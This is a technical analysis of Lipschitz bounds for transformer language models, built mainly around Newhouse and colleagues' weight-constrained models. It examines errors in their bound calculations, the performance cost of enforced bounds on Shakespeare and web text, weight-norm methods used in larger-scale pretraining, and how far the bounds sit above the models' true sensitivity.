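Their Shakespeare model is harder to reconcile with the formulas. It has three layers, a weight limit of around 2 and a reported bound below 2. If every norm were 2, the formulas would give a bound of about 2,000. The norms would have to be about 1.2 to give a bound of 2. The trained norms may have been that low, since the output matrix of every block started at zero and training lasted only 2,000 steps.

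Newhouse and colleagues released checkpoints, including one for their best Shakespeare model, whose norms could settle this. They did not release the 145-million-parameter models, so checking the 10²⁶⁴ bound would require training the model again.

### Errors and gaps in the calculation

Newhouse and colleagues appear to divide by 1.1289 one time too many. They scale GELU down so that its steepest slope is 1, then divide the MLP block's Lipschitz bound by 1.1289 again. The second division is valid when bounding the size of the vectors but not when bounding the slope. Correcting this has a negligible effect, raising the bound by about 6% for a limit of 1 and by a factor of about 4 for a limit of 16. The tables and totals above keep the published formula.

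The paper's written formula for how much attention can enlarge a vector also omits the factor of 1/3 that the block applies to attention's output. This leaves the bound valid but looser than necessary. Without the 1/3, the reconstruction for a limit of 16 would be about 10³³⁰ instead of 10²⁷⁵.

A more serious gap is that the proof assumes a single attention head, while the models have several. Suppose there are two heads with one value entry each, and two tokens have values (√2, 0) and (0, √2), both with RMS norm 1. If the first head attends to the first token and the second head to the second token, the output is (√2, √2), with RMS norm 1.41. With a single head, the output's norm could not exceed 1.

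With h heads, a safe correction multiplies the value term in the theorem by √h and the query and key terms by h. For the Shakespeare model, which has four heads, a unit-norm attention block would have a bound of 3.3 instead of 1. Twelve such blocks, joined by averaging residual connections, would raise the stack's bound from 1 to about 3. A bound of 10 would become about 30, which is still modest. With a norm limit of 16, the correction would add more than 30 to the bound's exponent. Real heads may never come close to these worst cases, but a certificate has to cover them.

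Other refinements would lower the bound, but not by enough to matter at high weight limits. For example, the theorem applies the largest of its three coefficients to all three changes. Keeping the coefficients separate would reduce each attention block's bound by about a third when the inputs are large. Over 12 blocks, that is a factor of 130, which lowers the exponent of 264 by only 2.

### Why LipsFormer's bound grows differently

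Newhouse and colleagues also trained a language model with LipsFormer's architecture and calculated a bound of 2 × 10¹²⁹. LipsFormer normalizes its queries, keys and values, so growth in the token vectors can't enlarge its attention bound, but the bound is still large because its theorem contains large constants. With ε = 10⁻⁶, τ = 12 and N = 128, the main term is about 4 × 10⁸ times the norm of the key matrix. Multiplied by a typical residual weight of 0.5 and compounded over 12 attention blocks, the constant 4 × 10⁸ contributes a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰ to the total bound.

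This number is not comparable with 10²⁶⁴ because LipsFormer's theorem uses Euclidean distance over the whole sequence instead of the max-over-tokens RMS norm. It is also probably too small, because Newhouse and colleagues set N to 128, the length of a query vector in each head, whereas N in the theorem is the number of tokens. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the main term would be 64 times larger in every attention block, which would add about 22 to the exponent.

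## How much language-model performance did an enforced bound cost?

Newhouse and colleagues found that an enforced bound did not measurably reduce performance on a small Shakespeare task but reduced it greatly on web text. There, the model with a bound of 10 predicted only about half as many tokens correctly as an ordinary transformer, and the model that matched the ordinary one needed four times as much training data.

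They measured performance mainly by *validation loss*, the average of −ln(p) over text the model didn't train on, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 27 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 27 tokens.

### Predicting Shakespeare one character at a time

The Shakespeare dataset has about one million characters. The bounded models are the small transformers that Newhouse and colleagues used to compare weight limits. They have three layers and 256-entry vectors, and they trained for 2,000 steps with Muon. The baseline comes from nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training small language models. It has six layers and 384-entry vectors, and it trained for 5,000 steps with AdamW.

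| Model | Lipschitz bound | Validation loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's baseline | none | 1.47 | 4.3 |
| Bounded model with 60% accuracy | below 2 | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| Bounded model with the lowest loss | below 6.02 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

The bounded models did better even though they were smaller and were trained on 2.5 times fewer characters. But the comparison can't show that the bound helped, because the optimizer, model size and training settings also differ. Newhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may come from the optimizer or the settings, and that the baseline may not be carefully tuned. Their figures come from the best of several hundred runs, selected by the same validation loss they report, so they probably make the bounded models look slightly better than they should.

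The other runs in their sweep, which include the small transformer trained with ordinary weight decay, are a fairer comparison. The lowest loss still came from a model with an enforced limit. Two small image networks, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8, both classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. So on small tasks, a much lower bound does not have to reduce accuracy. The transformer comparison lacks an ordinary model of the same size, with layer normalization, trained with Muon.

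Shakespeare may also be an unusually favorable test for an enforced bound. In 2,000 steps, the model trains on about 33 million characters, or about 30 passes through the text. With that much repetition, the model can start to memorize the text, and a limit on the weights may make this harder. That benefit would disappear on a dataset large enough for the model to train on each passage only once.

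The Shakespeare data is probably character-level, as Newhouse and colleagues' paper says, although the page where they released their data and checkpoints calls it word-level. A perplexity of 3.6 would be implausibly low for predicting whole words. This affects how to interpret the 60% accuracy, because guessing the next letter of a half-finished word is much easier than guessing the next word.

### Predicting web text

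For a harder test, Newhouse and colleagues used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on web text in the shortest time. It builds on Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 8.9 billion tokens to reach that loss. By February 2025 the record run took 0.7 billion tokens and about three minutes on eight H100 GPUs. This baseline is much stronger than the Shakespeare one because many people have competed to improve it. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists more than a dozen further changes, each saving an estimated 0.5 to 4 seconds.

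Newhouse and colleagues kept the contest's training setup but rebuilt the 145-million-parameter model with averaging residual connections, 1/d attention scaling and weight limits. They removed layer normalization, the normalization of queries and keys (QK norm), the tanh function that bounds the logits, the skip connections between distant layers and the learned scale parameters. They also replaced the squared ReLU activation, whose slope grows without limit, with the rescaled GELU.

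The table gives all of their results. The bounds are the published ones, which assume a single attention head.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 27 |
| Karpathy's baseline | none | 8.9 billion | – | 3.280 | 27 |
| "Modula" baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 37.4% | 3.491 | 33 |
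| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 62 |
| Limit 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 156 |
| Limit 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.810 | 45 |
| Limit 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 35 |
| Limit 8, spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 36 |
| Limit 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 27 |
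| No weight limit | none | 0.7 billion | diverged | diverged | – |

The model with a bound of 10 has almost six times the baseline's perplexity and predicts about half as many tokens correctly. The models with a limit of 8 lose 3 to 5 percentage points of accuracy, but their bounds are far too large to guarantee anything.

The constraint methods reached similar losses, except for the hard cap, which did worse. Newhouse and colleagues report a variance of 0.0008 in the final loss, or a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the gap of 0.015 between the soft cap and spectral normalization could be noise. The soft cap's bound is 24 orders of magnitude smaller than spectral normalization's at about the same loss, but neither bound is useful in practice.

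No run used a limit between 1 and 8, where a compromise might lie. If the model has 12 layers and every matrix is at its limit, the formulas that Newhouse and colleagues use give a bound of about 10⁷ for a limit of 2 and about 10⁵⁰ for a limit of 4. A limit of 2 worked well on Shakespeare with three layers, but the bound grows quickly with depth. A useful bound at 12 layers probably requires a limit very close to 1, unless the trained norms end up well below the limit.

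### The LipsFormer port

Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer for images. Newhouse and colleagues adapted it to text without adding their own weight limits, and the resulting model reached 30.1% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of about 10¹³⁰.

They trained the port with Muon to make the comparison as fair as they could. With AdamW, which the original used, it did much worse, with an accuracy of 22.7% and a loss of 4.86 after 1,770 steps. They report the Muon version's accuracy as 30.1% both in this comparison and in their main results, but its loss as 3.61 here and 4.130 there. One of the losses may be a mistake or come from a different run, so the accuracy is the safer figure.

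LipsFormer could probably do better on text than the port did. To match the official code, Newhouse and colleagues skipped each residual connection at random half the time during training. This technique, called drop path, mainly prevents overfitting. Qi and colleagues trained on each image 300 times, but the speedrun models train on each passage once, so they gain little from such strong regularization. Newhouse and colleagues also copied most training settings from their own model or the original LipsFormer instead of tuning them for the port.

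### Where the lost performance went

The bounded models differ from the speedrun baseline in many ways at once, and only some of the comparisons isolate a single cause.

| Comparison | What differs | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit 8 to limit 1, both with spectral normalization | Weight limit, and possibly the output scale | 3.582 to 5.047 |
| Speedrun to limit 8 with the soft cap | Architecture, normalization and weight limit | 3.280 to 3.567 |
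| No weight limit to limit 8 | Weight limit | diverged to 3.567 |
| Speedrun to limit 16 | Architecture, normalization, weight limit and four times the tokens | 3.280 to 3.280 |

Lowering the weight limit from 8 to 1 accounts for 1.47 of the 1.77 gap between the model with a bound of 10 and the baseline. The comparison is fairly clean, since both models use the same constraint method and the same amount of data.

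The formulas suggest that a weight-norm limit of 1 hurts performance so much because it restricts attention, the only way for a token to receive information from earlier tokens. With every weight norm at most 1, an attention block's output is at most a third of the size of its input, and the residual connection gives it a weight of 1/24. The 12 attention blocks together can therefore add at most 12/72, or 0.17, to the RMS norm of a vector in which the token's own embedding still has size 0.36. The limit also confines attention scores to a narrow range, so a token can't focus on the few earlier tokens that matter. A larger attention scale would widen the range, but a Lipschitz bound of 10 leaves little room for one. The model presumably relies heavily on the current token and a nearly uniform average of the earlier ones. With a limit of 8, attention can contribute up to 64 times as much, and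 its scores can vary far more.

No experiment isolates the effect of removing layer normalization, because no bounded architecture keeps it. The rebuilt model diverged without a weight limit, so it needed something to replace normalization. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that weight constraints are necessary to train without the usual stability measures. Their evidence is one failed run with settings that contestants had tuned for a normalized model. A lower learning rate or stronger weight decay might also have prevented the divergence.

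The "Modula" baseline might have helped here, but Newhouse and colleagues don't describe it. Modula is a software library based on the work of Large and colleagues, whose transformer combined averaging residual connections and 1/d attention scaling with layer normalization. If the baseline is the speedrun model with those same changes, the changes raised the loss by 0.21, more than the further 0.08 added by replacing normalization with a weight limit of 8. But this reading of the label is a guess.

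The gap of 0.29 between the speedrun model and the best model with a limit of 8 also includes the effects of changing the activation function, switching to averaging residual connections, and removing the skip connections and learned scales. Newhouse and colleagues didn't test these changes one at a time. Some of the gap may have little to do with Lipschitz bounds, since the speedrun contestants had kept the original features to make training faster.

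The activation could matter more when the weight limit is tight. Research on other networks with limited weight norms has found that ReLU weakens the gradient as it passes back through the layers. Brau and colleagues describe an alternative, Anil and colleagues' GroupSort, which sorts numbers within small groups. Because it only reorders them, it has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and doesn't weaken the gradient. GELU divided by 1.1289 has a slope of about 0.89 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones, so it also shrinks most changes. Newhouse and colleagues didn't try GroupSort in their transformers. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function, so the choice of activation may affect how easily a network trains more than what it can represent.

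The model with a limit of 1 multiplies its logits by a fixed 8. If this scale is too small, the model can't be confident even when it is right, which raises the loss. But multiplying a finished model's logits by a positive constant never changes which token scores highest, so small logits at the end can't alone explain the drop in accuracy from 36.2% to 21.2%. The scale also affects what the model learns during training, however. Newhouse and colleagues give the output scale only for this model, so the other runs may have used different values. They chose the weight limit and the attention and output scales by sweeping over settings, and say they found no principled way to select them.

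The only bounded model to match the baseline's loss was trained on 2.8 billion tokens, four times as many as the baseline. There are no results for a weight limit of 16 with 0.7 billion tokens or a limit of 8 with 2.8 billion, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in loss from 3.567 to 3.280 came from the looser weight limit and how much from the extra data. The baseline would also improve with 2.8 billion tokens, so the bounded model uses data less efficiently.

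The bounded model uses 3.2 times fewer tokens than Karpathy's original run, but it also includes Muon and other improvements that contestants had made since then, so the reduction is weak evidence about the effect of Lipschitz constraints.

Models with small Lipschitz bounds might generally need more training data. Brau and colleagues report that, in Prach and Lampert's experiments with Lipschitz-bounded image networks on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%, so large gains soon require enormous datasets. Nobody has measured a similar trend for language models. In the web-text runs, the amount of data changed only once, and the weight limit changed at the same time.

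### Two readings of the results

Newhouse and colleagues present their results mainly as a demonstration that transformers can be trained with enforced bounds. Unlike Qi and colleagues, they kept the weights near a chosen limit throughout training. Their models also trained stably without layer normalization, QK norm or the tanh on the logits, while the same architecture with no weight limit diverged. This result matters because it wasn't obvious that a competitive transformer could do without all of these measures.

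The evidence for stability comes from short runs of one fairly small model. Newhouse and colleagues wonder whether training would remain stable at larger scales, and note that the speed benefits they saw on small tasks faded on web text. Brau and colleagues consider it an open question whether the Lipschitz property is essential for training well. Models with bounds above 10¹⁰⁰ also trained stably, which suggests that a weight limit can provide stability without a meaningful bound on the whole network.

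Every model that predicted more than 30% of web-text tokens correctly had a bound above 10¹⁰⁰, and the only model with a small bound got 21.2% right. No model at this scale yet combines good language modelling with a bound small enough to give a useful guarantee about its behavior. The Shakespeare model has both, but it has only three layers and a far easier task.

The experiments measure how much accuracy models lose when their *calculated* bound is kept small, so they don't show that a small Lipschitz constant is incompatible with good performance. The calculation multiplies worst cases that may never occur together, so a model with a calculated bound of 10 probably has a true constant well below 10. A model with a true constant of 10 could predict text much better, but this method couldn't certify it. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore come from how the bound is calculated.

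The comparison is also between a heavily tuned baseline and a new design tuned with only a few sweeps. Better settings would probably close some of the gap, particularly for the models with a limit of 8. They seem less likely to close most of the gap at a limit of 1, where attention can contribute so little.

### Different bounds in Newhouse's thesis

*Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, gives the same accuracies for these results but higher bounds.

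| Result | Bound in the thesis | Bound in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, 60% accuracy | 4 | below 2 |
| Web text, 21% accuracy | 600 | below 10 |
| Web text, 39.4% accuracy | 10²⁷⁴ | 10²⁶⁴ |

Newhouse submitted the thesis in June 2025, shortly before the paper appeared, so the paper's figures are more recent. The matching accuracies suggest that the models are the same or nearly the same, and that the calculation of the bound changed. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The bound of 10²⁷⁴ is close to the 10²⁷⁵ that the paper's formulas give when every matrix is at a limit of 16, so the thesis may have used the weight limits instead of the measured norms. That wouldn't explain the bound of 600, because the same formulas give only 8 for a limit of 1.

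The difference between 10²⁶⁴ and 10²⁷⁴ has no practical importance, since neither bound gives a useful guarantee. The difference between 10 and 600 is more serious, because if 600 were correct, every certified radius for the only web-text model with a small bound would shrink by a factor of 60. The figure of 10 deserves some caution until someone recalculates the bound from the trained weights. Separately, correcting for multiple attention heads would raise it to about 30.

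### Replications and larger models

As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a conference review or independent replication of these experiments, or a larger language model with an enforced bound on the whole network. Some newer work controls weight norms in larger models to improve training. For example, *MuonGS* (2026) reports pretraining dense models with up to 400 million parameters, but its method lets the weight norms grow slowly and doesn't aim for a Lipschitz bound.

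Expense is unlikely to explain the lack of replication. Newhouse and colleagues published their code, and each web-text run takes 5 to 10 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The Shakespeare and image experiments take less than 5 minutes on a single GPU.

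## Do the weight constraints used in larger language-model training give a bound?

The weight constraints used in language-model pretraining don't usually give a useful Lipschitz bound, because the networks keep their normalization layers and plain residual connections. Since 2025, several groups have limited weight norms in models with up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 145 million in Newhouse and colleagues' web-text model. Their goal was faster and more stable training, not certificates. Their results are still relevant to Lipschitz bounds because they show how a weight limit affects performance when the rest of the architecture stays the same.

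### Why weight size affects training speed

When a normalization layer rescales a matrix's output to a standard size, doubling every weight in the matrix doesn't change the normalized output, so only the matrix's direction matters, meaning the relative sizes of its entries. The matrix's overall size, usually measured by the *Frobenius norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), still affects how quickly that direction changes. A step of length 0.1 turns a matrix of norm 10 by about 0.01 radians, but a matrix of norm 100 by only 0.001, so learning slows down if the weights grow during training.

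Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* to explain why weight decay helps. Once decay and updates balance, the angle of each step depends mainly on the learning rate times the decay strength. They trained two models with the same product, one with twice the learning rate and half the decay. The loss curves nearly overlapped, although the query and key norms in the layer they plotted were about twice as large in one model.

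A higher learning rate can't replace norm control, because it also makes the weights grow faster. *MuonGS* measures this effect by summing the ratio of learning rate to weight norm over 20,000 steps. In a 160-million-parameter model without decay, raising the learning rate 16-fold increased the sum only from 0.165 to 0.190. The best runs with decay reached 0.3 to 0.4, with a perplexity of about 22.0 instead of 22.5.

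All of this concerns how quickly the weights change during training. A method can control that without limiting how much the output changes when the input changes.

### Clipping attention scores

Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 with *MuonClip*, which adds a step called QK-Clip to Muon. QK-Clip addresses a problem described in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), in which the largest attention score rises steadily, often almost linearly, until attention becomes too concentrated and the gradients spike.

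*Motif 3* (2026), the technical report of a later model that also uses QK-Clip, describes the method. After each update, QK-Clip finds attention heads whose largest score before softmax exceeds a threshold and scales down their query and key matrices to bring the score back toward the threshold. It changes nothing else in the network's computation.

QK-Clip therefore limits the scores that appear on training text, not the norms of the matrices. If a head's query and key matrices both stretch one direction ten times as much as any other, and no training token points in that direction, the head could produce scores 100 times larger than any in training. The value matrices and MLP blocks have no limit.

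Some models don't need the clip. The 2025 study found no runaway score growth in a 160-million-parameter model that used RMSNorm in its attention. A model can also work with large scores. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) gives Kimi K2's threshold as 100 and reports maximum scores of about 4,800 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Further training with Muon changed that maximum by no more than 1%.

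### Fixing the Frobenius norm

Wen and colleagues propose *Hyperball*, which keeps each weight matrix at its starting Frobenius norm, R. At each step, Hyperball rescales the optimizer's update to norm ηR, where η is the learning rate, applies it, and rescales the weights back to norm R. Any optimizer can supply the update, and the version with Muon is called MuonH. Wen and colleagues constrain the attention and MLP matrices but leave the embeddings and normalization gains free. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes training a small model on a budget of about $5,000, uses MuonH for the same kind of matrices.

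A fixed Frobenius norm only loosely limits the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so a matrix can have the same norm with many moderate singular values or a single large one. With Hyperball's initialization, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 32. Its spectral norm can range from about 1, if all the singular values are equal, to about 32, if only one is nonzero.

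In practice the singular values seem to stay spread out. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm. Throughout training, it stayed within a constant factor of the value it would have if the singular values were evenly spread. A random matrix of this size starts with a spectral norm of about 2, so a trained one is probably much closer to 2 than to 32. You can also measure the exact spectral norm after training, so the looseness of the Frobenius limit isn't what rules out a bound.

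### Controlling the singular values more directly

An and colleagues also tested a fixed spectral norm. Their optimizer, MACRO, removes the part of the averaged gradient that would move the weights off the constraint, applies Muon's transformation to what is left, and rescales the weights after the step. MACRO made training less sensitive to rounding. When they stored the weights of a 240-million-parameter model in a 16-bit format, the loss rose by 1.15 with Muon but by only 0.02 to 0.03 with MACRO. The weights trained with Muon had grown so large that rounding erased many of the updates.

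Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* goes further and holds every singular value at 1. Its Lipschitz guarantee is about changes to the weights. For an input of length 1, changing the weights by ΔW moves a layer's output by at most the spectral norm of ΔW, which helps with choosing learning rates for different layers. A matrix whose singular values are all 1 also has a Lipschitz bound of 1 with respect to its input, so an MLP made entirely of such matrices and ReLU would have an end-to-end bound of 1. However, the only experiment trained a small MLP on CIFAR-10 for three epochs, and the post leaves open which constraint would suit attention.

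*Different Layers, Different Manifolds* tested the method in GPT-2 pretraining. The best configuration held the singular values of the attention matrices at 1 and applied a different constraint, DGram, to the MLP matrices. Swapping the two constraints made training diverge, so a constraint that works in one part of a transformer may fail in another.

The remaining methods are looser:

- **Muown.** Because longer rows drive the growth in the spectral norm, *Muown* trains the row lengths as separate variables with Adam, which stops that growth. But it sets no maximum, so a row can grow if that reduces the loss.
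- **Spectral clipping.** SPECTRA, the method in *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, shrinks the large singular values of each update, not of the weights. With weight decay, this limits the weights too, as it does with Muon.
- **Early stabilization.** *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints*, a 2026 workshop paper, finds that the largest singular value grows too quickly in two kinds of matrix, the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. Stabilizing only these matrices, and only early in training, improved both Muon and AdamW. The other matrices have no constraint, and these two have none later on.

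### How much the constraints helped

The table shows the main gains that the developers of each method report. SOAP and Lion are two other optimizers.

| Method | Parameters | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuonH | 1.2 billion | AdamW | AdamW needs 20–30% more tokens to reach the same loss |
| MuonH | 8 billion | AdamW | Loss lower by 0.04 |
| MACRO | 240 million to 1.2 billion | Muon | Perplexity 0.5–1.1% lower |
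| Muown | 124 million to 2.7 billion | Muon, SOAP, AdamW and Lion | Lower perplexity |
| SPECTRA | 124 million to 1.5 billion | The same optimizers without clipping | Lower validation loss |
| MuonGS | 160 and 400 million | MuonH | MuonH needs up to about 15% more tokens |

Part of MuonH's gain over AdamW comes from Muon. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay had an advantage of about 10% over AdamW. In a public benchmark based on the NanoGPT speedrun, MuonH and Muon with tuned weight decay reached nearly the same loss (3.2782 and 3.2790) in 3,325 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter comparison, Wen and colleagues chose the settings of both runs by hand. The improvements are therefore modest, but limiting the weights did not appear to make a model worse in any of these comparisons.

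The gains may not come from the constraint either. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduces the training dynamics of a Hyperball-style optimizer by changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule. It attributes those dynamics to larger steps relative to the weights early in training.

MuonGS is further evidence that fast training doesn't require a fixed norm. It removes the part of each Muon update that points along the current weights. The rest of the update is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras the squared norm grows only by the squared length of the step. Over 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, a 768 × 768 matrix with an initial Frobenius norm of 27.7 could reach a norm of about 13,900 with plain Muon, but no more than about 52 with MuonGS.

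MuonGS outperformed MuonH in longer training runs and in a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 135 million of its 1 billion parameters per token. If this holds at larger scales, developers who care only about speed may prefer to let the norms grow slowly, which would make it harder to choose a Lipschitz bound in advance.

### Why no useful bound follows

Wen and colleagues give the clearest reason that a weight limit implies no bound in these networks. A matrix W that follows RMSNorm computes

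W(γ ⊙ RMSNorm(h))

where h is the token's vector and γ is a vector of learned gains that multiply the normalized entries one by one. Dividing W by 10 and multiplying γ by 10 gives exactly the same output. A limit on W therefore doesn't prevent this layer from computing any function that it could compute before. Wen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the model loses no expressive power. But a limit that rules out no functions can't rule out the steep ones.

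The same argument applies to a spectral limit, and trained models seem to compensate in this way. An and colleagues found smaller learned gains when they fixed the weights at a larger norm.

You could limit the gains as well, but RMSNorm would still magnify small differences between vectors close to zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε, or 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. To see the effect on a whole network, we can consider a 12-layer transformer under very favorable assumptions: every weight matrix has an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1, every gain is 1, and the activation function has a slope of at most 1. It also has a single attention head and the 1/d scaling that Newhouse and colleagues' attention theorem requires.

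- Each MLP block has a bound of 316, which becomes 317 with a plain residual connection.
- Each attention block has a bound of 3 · 316, since the input supplies the queries, keys and values. With a plain residual connection, this is about 950.
- The 24 blocks together have a bound of (317 · 950)¹², or about 10⁶⁶.

This bound is smaller than the bounds of 10¹⁰⁵ or more for Newhouse and colleagues' models with a limit of 8, but it is also useless as a guarantee. Ordinary √d scaling, several heads or larger gains would increase it.

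Most of the 10⁶⁶ comes from vectors near zero, which may never occur. If every vector entering a normalization layer had an RMS norm of at least 1, RMSNorm would have a bound of 1. The MLP and attention connections would then have bounds of 2 and 4, and the 24 blocks together would have a bound of 8¹², or about 70 billion. This remaining factor comes from the plain residual connections. With averaging connections, the bound would be only 2.6 if the vectors kept an RMS norm of at least 1. But none of the methods above guarantees a minimum size, and averaging tends to shrink the vectors.

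### Where the cost of a bound may lie

An and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison with the 145-million-parameter model that lost so much accuracy at a weight limit of 1. Their spectral-limit multiplier is the same quantity as σ_max. The table gives validation perplexity at a learning rate of 0.008. In their main comparison, unconstrained Muon reached perplexities of 20.72 and 15.37 at the two model sizes in the table.

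| Weight limit | 240 million parameters | 600 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.10 | 15.43 |
| 1 | 20.68 | 15.31 |
| 2 | 20.54 | 15.28 |
| 5 | 20.46 | 15.29 |

With a limit of 1, both models did about as well as unconstrained Muon. Newhouse and colleagues' model with the same limit had a perplexity of 156, compared with 27 for their baseline. The two studies used different data and model sizes, and An and colleagues trained on far more tokens, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Evidently, a network with small weight norms can model language well when it has normalization layers with learned gains.

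One possible explanation is that the learnable gains in the normalization layers undo the limit. An and colleagues tested a 330-million-parameter model without the standard learnable RMSNorm layers, which removed those gains. The weight constraints still helped: the best validation loss was 2.739 with a spectral limit, 2.758 with a Frobenius limit and 2.813 with plain Muon, which also diverged at the highest learning rate. But the model kept normalization without gains after the attention block and after the embeddings, as well as QK norm and a normalization step inside the MLP, so it has no useful bound either. Nobody has run the same comparison with all normalization removed.

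QK norm may be especially important because it allows sharp attention with small weights. If every query and key has 128 entries and RMS norm 1, the usual √d scaling lets scores range from −11.3 to 11.3, so one token can receive almost 7 billion times the attention weight of another. With 1/d scaling and no extra attention scale, the ratio is at most 7.4.

This suggests that much of the accuracy lost at a bound of 10 came from removing normalization and restricting attention, both of which were necessary for the bound, and less from keeping the weights small.

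## How close are the bounds to a model's real sensitivity?

The bounds on the web-text models are almost certainly far above the models' true sensitivity, but no one seems to have measured how far. Newhouse and colleagues say their bounds may be loose, based on indirect evidence that the numbers inside the network are small. Researchers have tested sharper methods mostly on images or on single attention layers.

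### Trapping the true constant between two numbers

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is impractical, but it lies between the steepest slope anyone has found and the proved upper bound. Luo and colleagues explain that, for a function with a single output, the constant equals the gradient's greatest length over all inputs, so its length at any one input gives a lower bound.

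They adjust the input step by step to make the gradient longer, which raises the estimate. They used this search to check their proofs for common activation functions. For the sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, the search confirmed a constant of 1/4, whereas Scaman and Virmaux had given 1.

A language model's slope at a given prompt is the most that its matrix of derivatives, from embeddings to logits, can stretch a small change in the embeddings. For Euclidean distance, power iteration can estimate this slope with a few forward and backward passes.

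If the upper bound equals the steepest slope found by search, the Lipschitz constant is known. If they are far apart, either the bound is loose or the search missed the steepest point, and you can't tell which from the gap alone.

Attacks also give lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. If a change of length r flips a prediction that had margin m, the L2 constant is at least m / (√2 · r), by the formula for the certified radius. Brau and colleagues plotted a ResNet-56 that lost its margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07, so its constant is at least about 100.

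Even an exact Lipschitz constant can give a certificate smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. With two classes and a 1-Lipschitz score difference, the certificate equals that distance only if the difference falls at the full rate of 1 all the way to the boundary. If it falls at an average rate of 0.5, the certificate covers half the distance. A global bound has to hold where the function is steepest, and the function is less steep around most inputs.

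### Layers that stretch in different directions

Much of the looseness comes from the product rule, which overestimates whenever the layers' directions of greatest stretch don't line up. Take two matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [2, 0; 0, 0.5]

B = [1.41, −1.41; 0.35, 0.35]

Each doubles one direction and halves the direction perpendicular to it, so each has spectral norm 2 and the product rule gives 4. But A stretches (1, 0) the most, while B most stretches a direction 45° away from it. Applying A and then B gives

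BA = [2.83, −0.71; 0.71, 0.18]

which has spectral norm 2.99. The result depends on the angle between the two directions:

| Angle | Product rule | True spectral norm of BA |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 4 |
| 45° | 4 | 2.99 |
| 60° | 4 | 2.31 |
| 80° | 4 | 1.38 |
| 90° | 4 | 1 |

In two dimensions, the directions have to be quite far apart before the rule's error is large. In 768 dimensions, two random directions usually lie within about 4° of a right angle, so large errors should be common if each matrix strongly stretches only a few directions.

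That condition may fail for models trained with Muon. If every singular value of a square matrix is 16, the matrix stretches all directions equally, so it has no top direction that could be misaligned with another matrix's. Muon tends to push many singular values up to the limit, so the product rule might give a tighter bound for these matrices than for ones trained with AdamW.

The sum rule for residual connections has the same weakness. For 24 averaging connections around blocks with a bound of 2, it gives a bound of 2.7 for the stack. This assumes that a change in the input changes each block's output in the same direction as the signal it is added to. If each block doubled the change but turned it by a right angle, every connection would multiply distances by √((23/24)² + (2/24)²), or 0.96, and the whole stack would multiply them by about 0.4.

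### Small activations in the 10²⁶⁴ model

Newhouse and colleagues recorded the largest single activation value in their models on a batch of 393,000 tokens. It was 160 in the model with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and 148,480 in the unconstrained speedrun baseline. They conclude that their model operates far from the worst case.

If every weight norm is at the limit of 16, the formulas give an upper bound of about 10²⁰ on the RMS norm of token vectors at the last layer. The real vectors on this text were smaller than that bound by a factor of about 10¹⁸ or more, because a vector's RMS norm can't exceed the largest absolute value of its entries.

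But small activations don't make the bound useful. If every token vector had an RMS norm of at most 160 at every layer, the bound reconstructed from the formulas would still be about 10¹⁰⁸, down from 10²⁷⁵, because the weight norms of 16 enter the calculation at every block. It would also no longer hold for all inputs, since nothing forces the vectors to stay that small on other text.

The size of an activation doesn't measure how fast it changes with the input. The function sin(1000x) never goes above 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. Adding a constant of 148,480 to an activation makes it large without making it any more sensitive.

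The numbers for the other models also show little connection between activation size and bound:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 14 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 61 |
| Limit 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 71 |
| Limit 8, spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 103 |
| Limit 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 160 |
| Limit 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 292 |
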